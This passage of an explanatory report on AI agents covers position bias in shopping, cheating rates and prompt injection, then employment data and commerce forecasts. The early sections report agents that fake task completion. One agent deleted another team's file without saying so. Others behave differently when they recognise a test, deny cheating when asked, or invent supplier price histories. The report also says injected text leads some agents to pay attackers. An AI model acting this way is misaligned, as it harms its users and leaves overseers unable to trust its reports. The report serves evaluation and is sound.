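Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that the company's researchers released in November 2025, found that agents had a similar bias based on the order of offers. Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, with no real money involved. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did much worse in larger, more realistic searches. All of the models strongly tended to take the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30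 times more valuable to a business than a better offer. If real agents shop this way, businesses will compete on how fast they reply and neglect the product.

These biases could also distort prices for everyone. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes by shopping agents do little harm to a large market if they are random and independent, because they cancel out. But a million copies of one agent that prefers the top row all make the same mistake, which gives a great deal of power to whoever arranges the page, whether that is the shop, the agent's provider or an advertiser.

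Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be less biased. A provider can easily test for the bias by showing its agent the same products in a different order and checking whether the choice changes.

### How often agents cheat on their own users

An agent can also cheat its own user by making a task look finished when it isn't or by breaking a rule to finish it, which is known as reward hacking. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests that includes this behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

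The rates differ greatly between models. The table's last column assumes the user checks every task and catches 39% of the cheating, the share of hidden defects that people caught in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Per 1,000 tasks | Left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 49 |
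| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 | 310 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 383 |

If a check costs $10 of the user's time, checking all 1,000 tasks costs $10,000. That is about $41 per case caught with Flash, but more than $3,000 with Astra, so few Astra users would check, and all eight cases would get through.

Real users probably won't see these exact rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the average over the 25 scenarios, so it can be low even if a model often cheats in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its attempts at one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. It would cheat on 200 of every 1,000 tasks for a user whose work was all like that scenario, and on none for a user whose work was like the others.

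The scenarios also have to offer a way to cheat, because they test whether agents will take it. Many everyday errands don't offer one. For example, it is hard to fake a restaurant booking for long, because the user will arrive and find no table. This suggests that the measured rates of cheating are too high for everyday errands, though they may be about right for long coding jobs, where shortcuts are common and hard to see.

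Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Andon Labs had published a paper about its vending test, and Fable 5.2 remembered it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The agent treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. Yet with real customers a few weeks later, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales. Suspicion lowered the score on the vending test, but it could raise the score on a test of honesty if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching.

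Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives one reason to care about cheating on small jobs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes supporting research, published by Anthropic in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low cheating rate doesn't show that an agent is honest overall, since it can be fairly honest with its user and dishonest with everyone else. Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, among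 the lowest rates, yet it was still inventing price histories for its suppliers in September.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or message, and an agent mistakes it for its user's instructions. An agent with a payment card might then pay the wrong person. In the Magentic Marketplace tests, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at manipulation, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the attacker.

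Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how often attacks on agents succeed. In August 2025 it tested attacks on its own browser agent, and 23.6% worked without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, the system card (the safety document released with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported results on a test built by Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so today's rates are probably lower, but repeated attempts are still likely to improve an attacker's chances. An attacker can put a different version of an attack on every page of a website at almost no cost.

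These percentages aren't comparable with the cheating rates, because they apply only when somebody attacks the agent. If 10 of every 1,000 tasks lead the agent to a hostile page and 5% of attacks succeed, the user should expect one successful attack in every 2,000 tasks. If each hostile page allows ten attempts, the user should expect about seven in the same number of tasks.

### What safeguards cost in convenience

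The most dependable safeguards take decisions away from the agent, which also removes some of the benefit of delegating. Anthropic's browser agent asked the user before it bought anything or shared personal data, and the company blocked it from some categories of site, including financial services. Blocking an agent from a bank's website prevents it from being tricked there, but also means the user can't have it question a charge on the site.

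Requiring a user to approve each deal would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard in Anthropic's market, but approval takes time, and the cost of that time is proportionally higher for small purchases. If reading and approving a deal takes two minutes, a user who values their time at $40 an hour spends $1.33 worth of it on each deal. That is 11% of the market's median price of $12, but only about 0.2% of the price of a $600 flight. Letting the agent buy without asking below a set amount would avoid most of that cost, but it wouldn't stop an agent from overpaying by $2.45 every time.

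Caution built into the model can also cost money, as Astra's rejected customers show. Procedures seem to be better value. Making Claudius look up the cost before quoting a price took no human time, though it meant higher prices and longer waits for customers. In the second phase, Anthropic still didn't let the agent pay for anything itself, and a person had to approve every order.

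## Employment records and the claims made about jobs

If agents save as much labour as their sellers hope, employers should need fewer people to do the same work. AI executives have predicted this since before most agents went on sale, and economists now have several years of employment records to compare with the predictions. The records show fewer young people getting into some office jobs, but they don't show mass unemployment. Economists disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

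### What executives have predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei's position has shifted since.

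| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), September 2024 | AI will bring prosperity as hard to imagine now as today's would have been for a lamplighter | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025 | AI will write code like a mid-level engineer and eventually reduce the need for people | "Probably in 2025" for the AI, none for the jobs |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could go, with unemployment at 10% to 20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 |
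| Amodei, January 2026 | AI is a general substitute for human labour and could create a lasting underclass | None |
| Amodei, May 2026 | If AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become ten times as productive | None |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Lasting job loss may be an intrinsic property of the technology | None |
| Peter McCrory (Anthropic's head of economics), July 2026 | AI won't noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 |

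Only Amodei's first prediction and McCrory's give dates for what will happen to jobs, and both could be right. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. It could stay near that level until July 2027 and still reach 10% by May 2030. Zuckerberg's date for the AI engineer has passed, and METR's tests from late 2025 suggest he was too optimistic.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presents Amodei's May 2026 claims about jobs as a change of narrative. Amodei had invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once they can use it more efficiently. But if each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays level only if customers buy ten times as much. That is plausible for software, which many firms would want more of at a lower price, but much less so for payroll, because a firm with 100 employees needs only 100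 payslips.

Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports that Anthropic has since outlined how US jobs could change under three levels of disruption. The one in five refers to all office jobs, while Amodei's 2025 prediction of one in two covered only entry-level ones. If fewer than 40% of office jobs are entry-level, losing one in five of all office jobs would mean more losses than Amodei predicted.

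All of these speakers have something to gain. A firm warned that AI could replace half of its junior staff also learns how much it might save by buying AI, and Amodei gave his warning after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's newest models. But he also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which would have cost Anthropic about $500 million in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can also profit from optimism about jobs. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) repeats a Business Insider report that executives including Amodei and Altman played down job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. That motive can't explain everything, because Amodei returned to his warnings in June, about four months before Anthropic filed its S-1.

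### Job cuts credited to AI

Soon after Zuckerberg's prediction, Meta announced plans to cut 5% of its staff. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, cut 500 jobs in 2025, or 5% of its staff, and cited AI. Axios also treats cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft and 1,500 at Walmart as early signs of AI replacing workers, though it quotes neither company citing AI.

The cuts grew larger in 2026. In February, Jack Dorsey laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half the staff of Block, the payments company he runs, and attributed the decision to AI, according to America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*. Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but Briefly notes that the company said it made the cuts to reduce bureaucracy. In the first quarter of 2026, US technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs and cited AI for nearly half of them, according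 to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*.

Employers have good reasons to attribute layoffs to AI, whether or not it has taken over the work. Citing AI sounds forward-looking, whereas citing overhiring in 2021 means admitting a mistake. Altman has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen has called AI an excuse used by overstaffed firms. Both men benefit if the public doesn't blame AI for lost jobs. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute, adds that some firms seem to cut staff to free up cash for AI investment. AI is the reason for those layoffs, but they aren't evidence that an agent can do the work.

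A better test is whether the firm later hires people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting customer-service staff again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. Its union objected that calls were increasing, and the bank reversed the decision the next month. These cases show that managers can overestimate AI, but they involved systems older than today's agents, so they don't show that customer-service jobs are safe from it.

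### How researchers look for an effect

Announcements cover only a small part of the economy, so economists look for patterns in the employment records of millions of workers. They start with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used ratings, from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, give a task 1 point if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. If customer-service workers spent half the day answering routine questions (1), 30% updating records (0.5) and 20% calming angry customers (0), the occupation's exposure score would be 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65.

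These ratings measure what AI could do, which is often far more than people use it for. Anthropic therefore built a measure based on how people use Claude at work. It gives full weight to tasks Claude automates and half weight to tasks it assists with. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but by this measure Claude covered only 33% in early 2026. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer-service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

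Researchers then compare exposed and less exposed occupations before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Suppose each group had 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in that month, and that by June 2026 the exposed group had shrunk to 890 while the less exposed group had grown to 1,100. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate, it would also have 1,100 workers, so it is 210 workers, or 19%, short of that number.

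This comparison removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. It doesn't remove causes that affect exposed jobs more. For example, exposed jobs employ more graduates, and graduate jobs might have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. To check, a researcher can split each group by education:

| Type of job | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, mostly graduates | 800 | 680 | −15% |
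| Exposed, few graduates | 200 | 210 | +5% |
| Less exposed, mostly graduates | 200 | 188 | −6% |
| Less exposed, few graduates | 800 | 912 | +14% |

The totals are still 890 and 1,100, but the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs is only 9 percentage points, both among graduate jobs and among the others. More than half of the original 21-point gap came from differences in education between the groups. Researchers account for interest rates and remote work in much the same way, by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to each.

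### Young workers on US payrolls

The totals in this example match the main result of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), but the split by education is invented. The paper uses data from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. This is a 19% shortfall in the exposed occupations relative to the others, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

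Young people are losing out on jobs exposed to AI mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers leave these jobs has fallen at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. It would have risen if firms were replacing existing staff. Most of this change therefore doesn't appear in layoff announcements.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for the 18-percentage-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap stays at 18 points after allowing for interest rates and falls to 15 under one way of allowing for remote work. Leaving out technology firms or computing jobs also makes little difference, so a correction of overhiring in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation.

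Education is the main difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. It is unclear whether this adjustment improves the estimate. If young graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is right. But AI is especially good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach. If that is why firms need fewer graduates, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

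The timing also makes AI a more plausible cause of the later job losses than of the earlier ones. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain. The decline then continued for more than three years, which is hard to explain as a return to normal. But SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring for exposed jobs started to fall after US interest rates rose in March 2022 and before ChatGPT existed. With further adjustments, the drop becomes noticeable only in 2024, when AI was much more capable and more firms used it.

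The best evidence that AI plays some part is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, while there was no such pattern where they mostly use it as an aid. An explanation based on interest rates or remote work wouldn't predict this difference. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

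The 19% also shouldn't be applied to the whole country, because the sample favours larger firms and includes only those that stayed with ADP throughout. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than others. Some young people may have found work with employers that the payroll sample misses, such as small new firms. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey could also explain part of the difference.

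### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Comparing occupations doesn't show whether the firms that stopped hiring young people were the ones using AI. Denmark has better data for that question. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of hours and pay. They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

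Encouraging chatbot use made no detectable difference to total hours worked, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young people's share of employment in Denmark fell by roughly 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. At most, chatbots could have reduced the share at these workplaces by an extra 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged their use, that would account for 0.14 points of the national decline (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter.

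About 85% of chatbot users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks in their jobs, and some had new tasks such as checking AI output. Hardly any reported a change in pay, which matches the official records. An employer that buys AI to cut its wage bill may therefore get more or better work instead, which can still justify the price.

The Danish comparison would miss a drop in junior hiring if firms with and without chatbots both cut back because they expected AI to replace juniors soon. Axios reported in 2025 that chief executives were privately discussing whether to pause hiring until they knew what AI could do. If firms did pause, predictions like Amodei's could have reduced the number of jobs open to young people before any agent could do the work.

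In the United States, SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that adopted business AI products grew by 10% over the following two years. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, because a firm that is already growing has more money to spend on AI products.

### Why national figures show so little

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the mix of occupations across the whole economy has changed since ChatGPT's release, because widespread automation would leave a smaller share of people in vulnerable jobs. According to Brookings' account of its joint work with the Lab, the labour market was broadly stable after 33 months. With data through March 2026, the Lab still found no statistically significant drop in employment in the most exposed sectors. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the mix of occupations is changing at a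 similar pace to when computers and the internet spread, though somewhat faster in the early months.

This can be true even if employment among young workers has fallen a lot. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers lowers total employment by about 0.6% (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which growth elsewhere can easily offset.

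Unemployment is another insensitive measure of AI's effect on jobs. Since 2022 it has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed, according to SIEPR. Anthropic also found no clear increase for exposed workers, and calculates that its method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, which would be enough to reveal a white-collar recession. But many graduates who can't find a first job have no previous occupation, so researchers can't count them as exposed. Unemployment also misses those who go back to university or take a different job. The rate among recent US graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

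To avoid this problem, Anthropic also counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate for exposed jobs was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the same national survey and found no detectable change in how often young people without work entered the most exposed jobs. The two results are compatible because the second estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be anything from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 31%.

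| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, data to June 2026 | Ages 22 to 25 in more and less exposed jobs on ADP payrolls | 19% shortfall |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | New job starts at ages 22 to 25 in a national survey | 14% fall in exposed jobs, barely significant |
| *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | Young people's entry into exposed jobs from outside work | No detectable change, but a wide range |
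| Humlum and Vestergaard, data to December 2024 | Danish workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | No effect on hours above 2% |
| Yale Budget Lab, data to March 2026 | Employment in the most exposed US sectors | No significant drop |
| SIEPR, 2026 | Unemployment of the most and least exposed workers | Similar rises |

The results differ mostly because the studies measure different things. It is reasonably well established that hiring of young people has weakened in US office jobs exposed to AI, at least among larger firms. AI probably explains some of this, but nobody has measured how much. There is good evidence that there have been no large job losses across the whole workforce so far.

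### Call centres

Customer service should be one of the first places where agents replace people. The work consists largely of conversations and record-keeping, employers already measure it closely, and some agents resolve queries without human help. SIEPR describes a study of one large call centre where an AI assistant that only helped staff answer customers raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% overall, and by 30% among novices and less skilled workers. If the number of queries had stayed the same, the centre would have needed about 13% fewer people (1 − 1/1.15).

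The number of customer-service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest official count, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. The magazine dates the start of the decline to 2024, when AI was spreading, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it.

Employers can make such cuts without laying anyone off, because 30% to 45% of US call-centre staff leave each year. At the lower rate, a firm that stopped replacing leavers would shrink by 3.7% in about six weeks. The same pattern appears in the payroll data, and it hurts people who would have applied for those jobs.

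The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its call-centre workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Enterprise DNA's *AI Is Booming. So Why Are Offshore Call Centers Growing?*

Cost probably explains much of the difference. According to Outsource Accelerator, an outsourcing trade site, call-centre workers earn an average of $2,866 a month in the United States and between $243 and $1,948 in the Philippines. Suppose each worker resolves 1,000 queries a month, or about six an hour. Wages then come to $2.87 per query in the United States and between $0.24 and $1.95 in the Philippines. At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolved query, an agent is far cheaper than the American worker but costs more than any Filipino worker who earns less than $990 a month. Human staff also need offices and managers, so the wage at which an agent becomes cheaper is actually below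 $990, but the agent still threatens American jobs first.

AI may also help employers move work abroad. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research showing that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that something similar is happening with labour, as lower language barriers make it easier for firms to hire across borders. An AI assistant that helps novices most would strengthen this effect. In that case, AI could reduce American employment and raise Philippine employment without replacing many people overall.

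The growth in the Philippines is weak evidence about recent AI because about two-thirds of the period from 2016 to 2025 came before ChatGPT's release. Hiring could have slowed a lot since then and the workforce would still have nearly doubled.

### Chatbots, coding tools and agents

Hardly any of this evidence is about agents that work unsupervised. The Danish records end in December 2024, a month before OpenAI released Operator. The US payroll data run to June 2026, so they cover the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code but end before Grok Bot, Muse and Dots went on sale.

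The shortfall among young workers shows no sign of having grown faster once coding agents became popular, as it should have if the agents had made a big difference. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, an average of about 0.5 percentage points a month, and grew by another 4 points over the next 11 months, or about 0.4 a month. These figures are too rough to show that growth slowed. The shortfall also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing jobs, where coding agents would have the most direct effect.

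Employment of young software developers has fallen sharply since 2022, but employment in coding-heavy occupations as a whole is still growing slowly. Online job postings for developers have risen faster than those for other occupations over the past year, according to SIEPR. Firms may be commissioning more software because it has become cheaper, as the Jevons paradox would predict, while relying on experienced developers to direct the agents and check their code.

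McCrory gives a similar explanation for why unemployment has stayed low. He points out that no occupation in the US government's database has all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that people who know more about a subject get better results from the model. This is reassuring for experienced staff, who are needed to catch agents' mistakes, but less so for juniors, who used to do the simple tasks that agents do best. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may later have too few experienced people to supervise its agents.

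Agents can also earn their providers a lot of money before any effect on jobs shows in national statistics. At its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue would pay about 1.1 million people $60,000 each. Even if every dollar had replaced an American's wages, that would be only 0.7% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States. If customers had saved three dollars in wages for each dollar they spent, it would be about 2%. A loss of that size among exposed workers would probably be visible if they stayed unemployed, but much harder to see if they found worse jobs.

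## Surveys and forecasts of what agents will be worth

In surveys, managers report whether the agents their firms bought were worth the money, which employment records can't show. Forecasts project managers' hoped-for gains to 2030 and beyond. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or advice about it.

### What businesses say they have saved

The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 companies in 2026. The most common target, chosen by 37%, was to cut costs by 11% to 20%. Among companies that measured the result, nearly 40% had saved 10% or less. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 43% had saved more than 10%, and 14% more than 21%. The Star's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026) describes these as savings from automation, so they probably include older software as well as agents.

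Supervision may explain part of the shortfall. Only 7% of the companies run fully autonomous agents. At 38%, a person must approve the agent's actions, and at another 32%, a person steps in when the agent meets a case it can't handle. Bain approves of this caution but thinks many firms had budgeted for full automation. Suppose a firm expects an agent to save $20 of labour on each of 100,000 invoices, at a cost of $5 per invoice, for a gain of $1.5 million. If approving each invoice takes $8 of an employee's time, the gain falls to $700,000.

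Half of the companies that met their savings targets let agents handle at least the routine cases alone, compared with 38% of those that missed their targets. Giving agents more independence may have saved money, or these companies may have had orderly, predictable work that made both the independence and the savings possible.

Even so, 90% of the companies are raising their budgets, and 44% plan to fund new AI with savings from earlier automation. The firm with the invoices would have less than half the money it had counted on. Providers' sales therefore depend partly on savings that customers expect but haven't made.

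*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) separates regular use of agents from trials, using a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June.

| Use of agents at the respondent's organisation | Revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller |
|---|---|---|
| At scale in at least one part of the business | 40% | 22% |
| Pilots or experiments only | 33% | 37% |
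| None | 27% | 41% |

The 40% is up from 27% in 2025, while the share among smaller organisations has hardly changed. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said it made them personally more productive. An employee on $60,000 who saves 5% of their time frees up $3,000 worth of hours, but the firm still pays $60,000. Its profit rises only if it turns those hours into extra sales or a smaller wage bill. Something similar happened with the Danish workers, who spent their saved time on other tasks.

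Some of the gains come at the expense of software companies. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. About 20% said the cost of running AI limited how much they used it.

### Sellers' surveys and cancelled projects

Companies that sell agents publish more favourable results. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* reports that 80% of organisations get measurable returns. CrewAI, which sells tools for building agents, found that 69% of companies cited significant cuts in operating costs, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). BCG, by contrast, reports that 60% of companies get little or no value from AI. The consultants aren't neutral either, since they sell help to companies that are disappointed with their AI.

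Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of question. In an earlier survey by Bain, executives said that 80% of their uses of generative AI had met or exceeded expectations, but only 23% of the executives could tie their projects to new revenue or lower costs.

The best-known figure on cancelled projects is a prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls (*Enterprise AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Jitterbit, which sells automation software, counters that only 2.5% of the organisations it surveyed reported a failed project or a negative return.

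Those figures conflict less than they seem to, because Gartner's forecast is about individual projects, while Jitterbit surveyed whole organisations. Jitterbit's average respondent runs 28 agents, and a firm with that many could scrap 12 of them (43%) and still truthfully report that its AI pays. Jitterbit also surveyed only businesses that had already begun using AI. AI News reports that another software seller, OutSystems, surveyed 1,879 IT leaders, and nearly half said most of their agent projects had moved from pilot to production. Many projects therefore remain unfinished, but pilots that are still running have not been cancelled.

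### What the $3 trillion to $5 trillion forecast counts

The most quoted forecast of shopping by agents also comes from McKinsey. In *The agentic commerce opportunity*, Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025) expect agents to "orchestrate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer sales worldwide by 2030, including $900 billion to $1 trillion in the United States. According to a footnote, they combined US Census data with forecast adoption rates, so the result depends heavily on how quickly McKinsey assumes people will take up agents.

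"Orchestrate" may cover far more than buying. *The automation curve in agentic commerce* (Mahajan, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total but describes it as what agents could "mediate". It describes several grades of agent, the simplest of which only gives advice. Such an agent might compare three pairs of headphones and leave the shopper to choose and pay. If McKinsey counts that purchase, a $300 pair adds $300 to the total even though the agent never handled money. McKinsey's *Europe's agentic commerce moment* also applies the total to agents that influence what people discover and decide.

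The forecast covers only goods and excludes purchases by businesses. The services it leaves out include travel, which makes up about half of what Instinct's users buy.

Two other forecasts for the United States are much lower than McKinsey's. Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) forecasts that agents will account for $190 billion to $385 billion of online sales by 2030, or 10% to 20%. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) gives $300 billion to $500 billion, or 15% to 25%. Both imply total US online sales of about $2 trillion. McKinsey's US figure would equal roughly half of that total, though it may include sales in physical shops. Online shopping took about 25 years to reach one-sixth of US retail sales, according to the investment firm Activant Capital.

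Bain's definition is loose too. It includes purchases that an agent has "initiated, influenced, or completed" but excludes those where AI helped only with search or discovery. Bain concludes that AI will complete up to a quarter of transactions. That doesn't follow, because the total includes purchases that agents only influenced.

Most of these sales would have happened without agents. In a Morgan Stanley note quoted by Briefly, agents add at most $115 billion to the bank's forecast for all online sales in 2030. If that figure corresponds to the higher estimate of $385 billion, the other $270 billion, or 70%, is money that people would have spent online anyway. Some of the $115 billion would presumably come out of physical shops. EMARKETER estimates that even full adoption of agents that handle the whole purchase would raise US online sales only about 12% above its baseline by 2030. Shifted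 spending can still be valuable to the provider that captures it, but it doesn't increase retailers' total sales.

A provider would earn only a small part of any of these totals. The table uses an assumed commission of 2%, first on every sale and then on a quarter of them. It includes the lower case because a shop has little reason to pay for advice it didn't ask for or to pay a provider it has no agreement with.

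| Forecast for 2030 | What the publisher sells | Sales | 2% of all sales | 2% of a quarter of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumacher and colleagues (McKinsey), worldwide | Consulting | $3–5 trillion | $60–100 billion | $15–25 billion |
| Schumacher and colleagues (McKinsey), US | Consulting | $900 billion–1 trillion | $18–20 billion | $4.5–5 billion |
| Bain, US | Consulting | $300–500 billion | $6–10 billion | $1.5–2.5 billion |
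| Morgan Stanley, US | Banking and investment research | $190–385 billion | $3.8–7.7 billion | $1–1.9 billion |

All providers would share these commissions. Anthropic alone, at its third-quarter pace, already takes in $68 billion a year, mostly from businesses that pay for usage. So even if McKinsey is right about sales, shopping could be a smaller business for AI companies than office work.

The commission also has to cover the cost of the agent's computing. At 2%, a $60 cabin bag brings in $1.20. A careful search might cost the provider $5, about a quarter of the API price of one LifeVal errand by GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. At that cost, the user has to spend $250 before the provider breaks even. Commissions may therefore suit flights and televisions better than groceries, the category that Morgan Stanley thinks could grow most.

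Each publisher has a reason to prefer a large number. McKinsey and Bain advise retailers, who are more likely to pay for advice about agents if they expect agents to take sales from them. In the McKinsey report, the senior partner Lareina Yee tells retailers that this is "not a wait-and-see moment". Morgan Stanley's clients trade shares in the companies that would gain or lose from agents.

### Whether people would trust an agent with their money

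In December 2025, Bain reported that most US shoppers weren't comfortable letting AI handle a purchase from start to finish. McKinsey and ICSC, a trade group for shopping centres, later surveyed 3,004 US consumers, and ICSC (2026) announced the results in April. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, 43% of them would trust an agent with simple purchases. This figure is second-hand, but it also suggests that most consumers are reluctant to let AI buy things for them.

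The two questions aren't equivalent, because a "simple purchase" suggests something like a pack of batteries, while a purchase from start to finish could be of anything. Activant Capital makes a similar distinction between an agent that picks the cheapest well-rated batteries, which might help the user, and one that orders the user's next car.

People are more willing to take advice from AI. CX Dive reports that 68% of respondents in the ICSC survey had used at least one AI tool while shopping in the previous three months, and 62% had used AI to compare brands, models, prices or reviews. Bain found that the share of US consumers who research products with AI rose from 36% in March 2025 to 59%.

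Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that 23% of Americans had bought something through AI in the previous month. Few people then had an agent that could pay for anything, so most of these buyers probably asked a chatbot for advice and then bought the product themselves. The estimate therefore may not contradict Americans' reluctance.

The 10 million Muse accounts don't contradict it either. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, so 10 million people are only about 3% of them. Muse could grow to several times that size even if most people still refused to let an agent shop for them. Some users may also have signed up without ever connecting a card.

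Shopping surveys also provide little evidence of whether people would let an agent read their email, which an agent such as Muse or a Dot needs for much of its work. Someone might let an agent spend $20 on detergent, because a refund would fix a mistake, but not let it read ten years of messages, because nothing can undo a leak. Providers can measure the share of users who have connected a mailbox or a card, which would be better evidence than survey answers.

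### What insiders and outsiders expect

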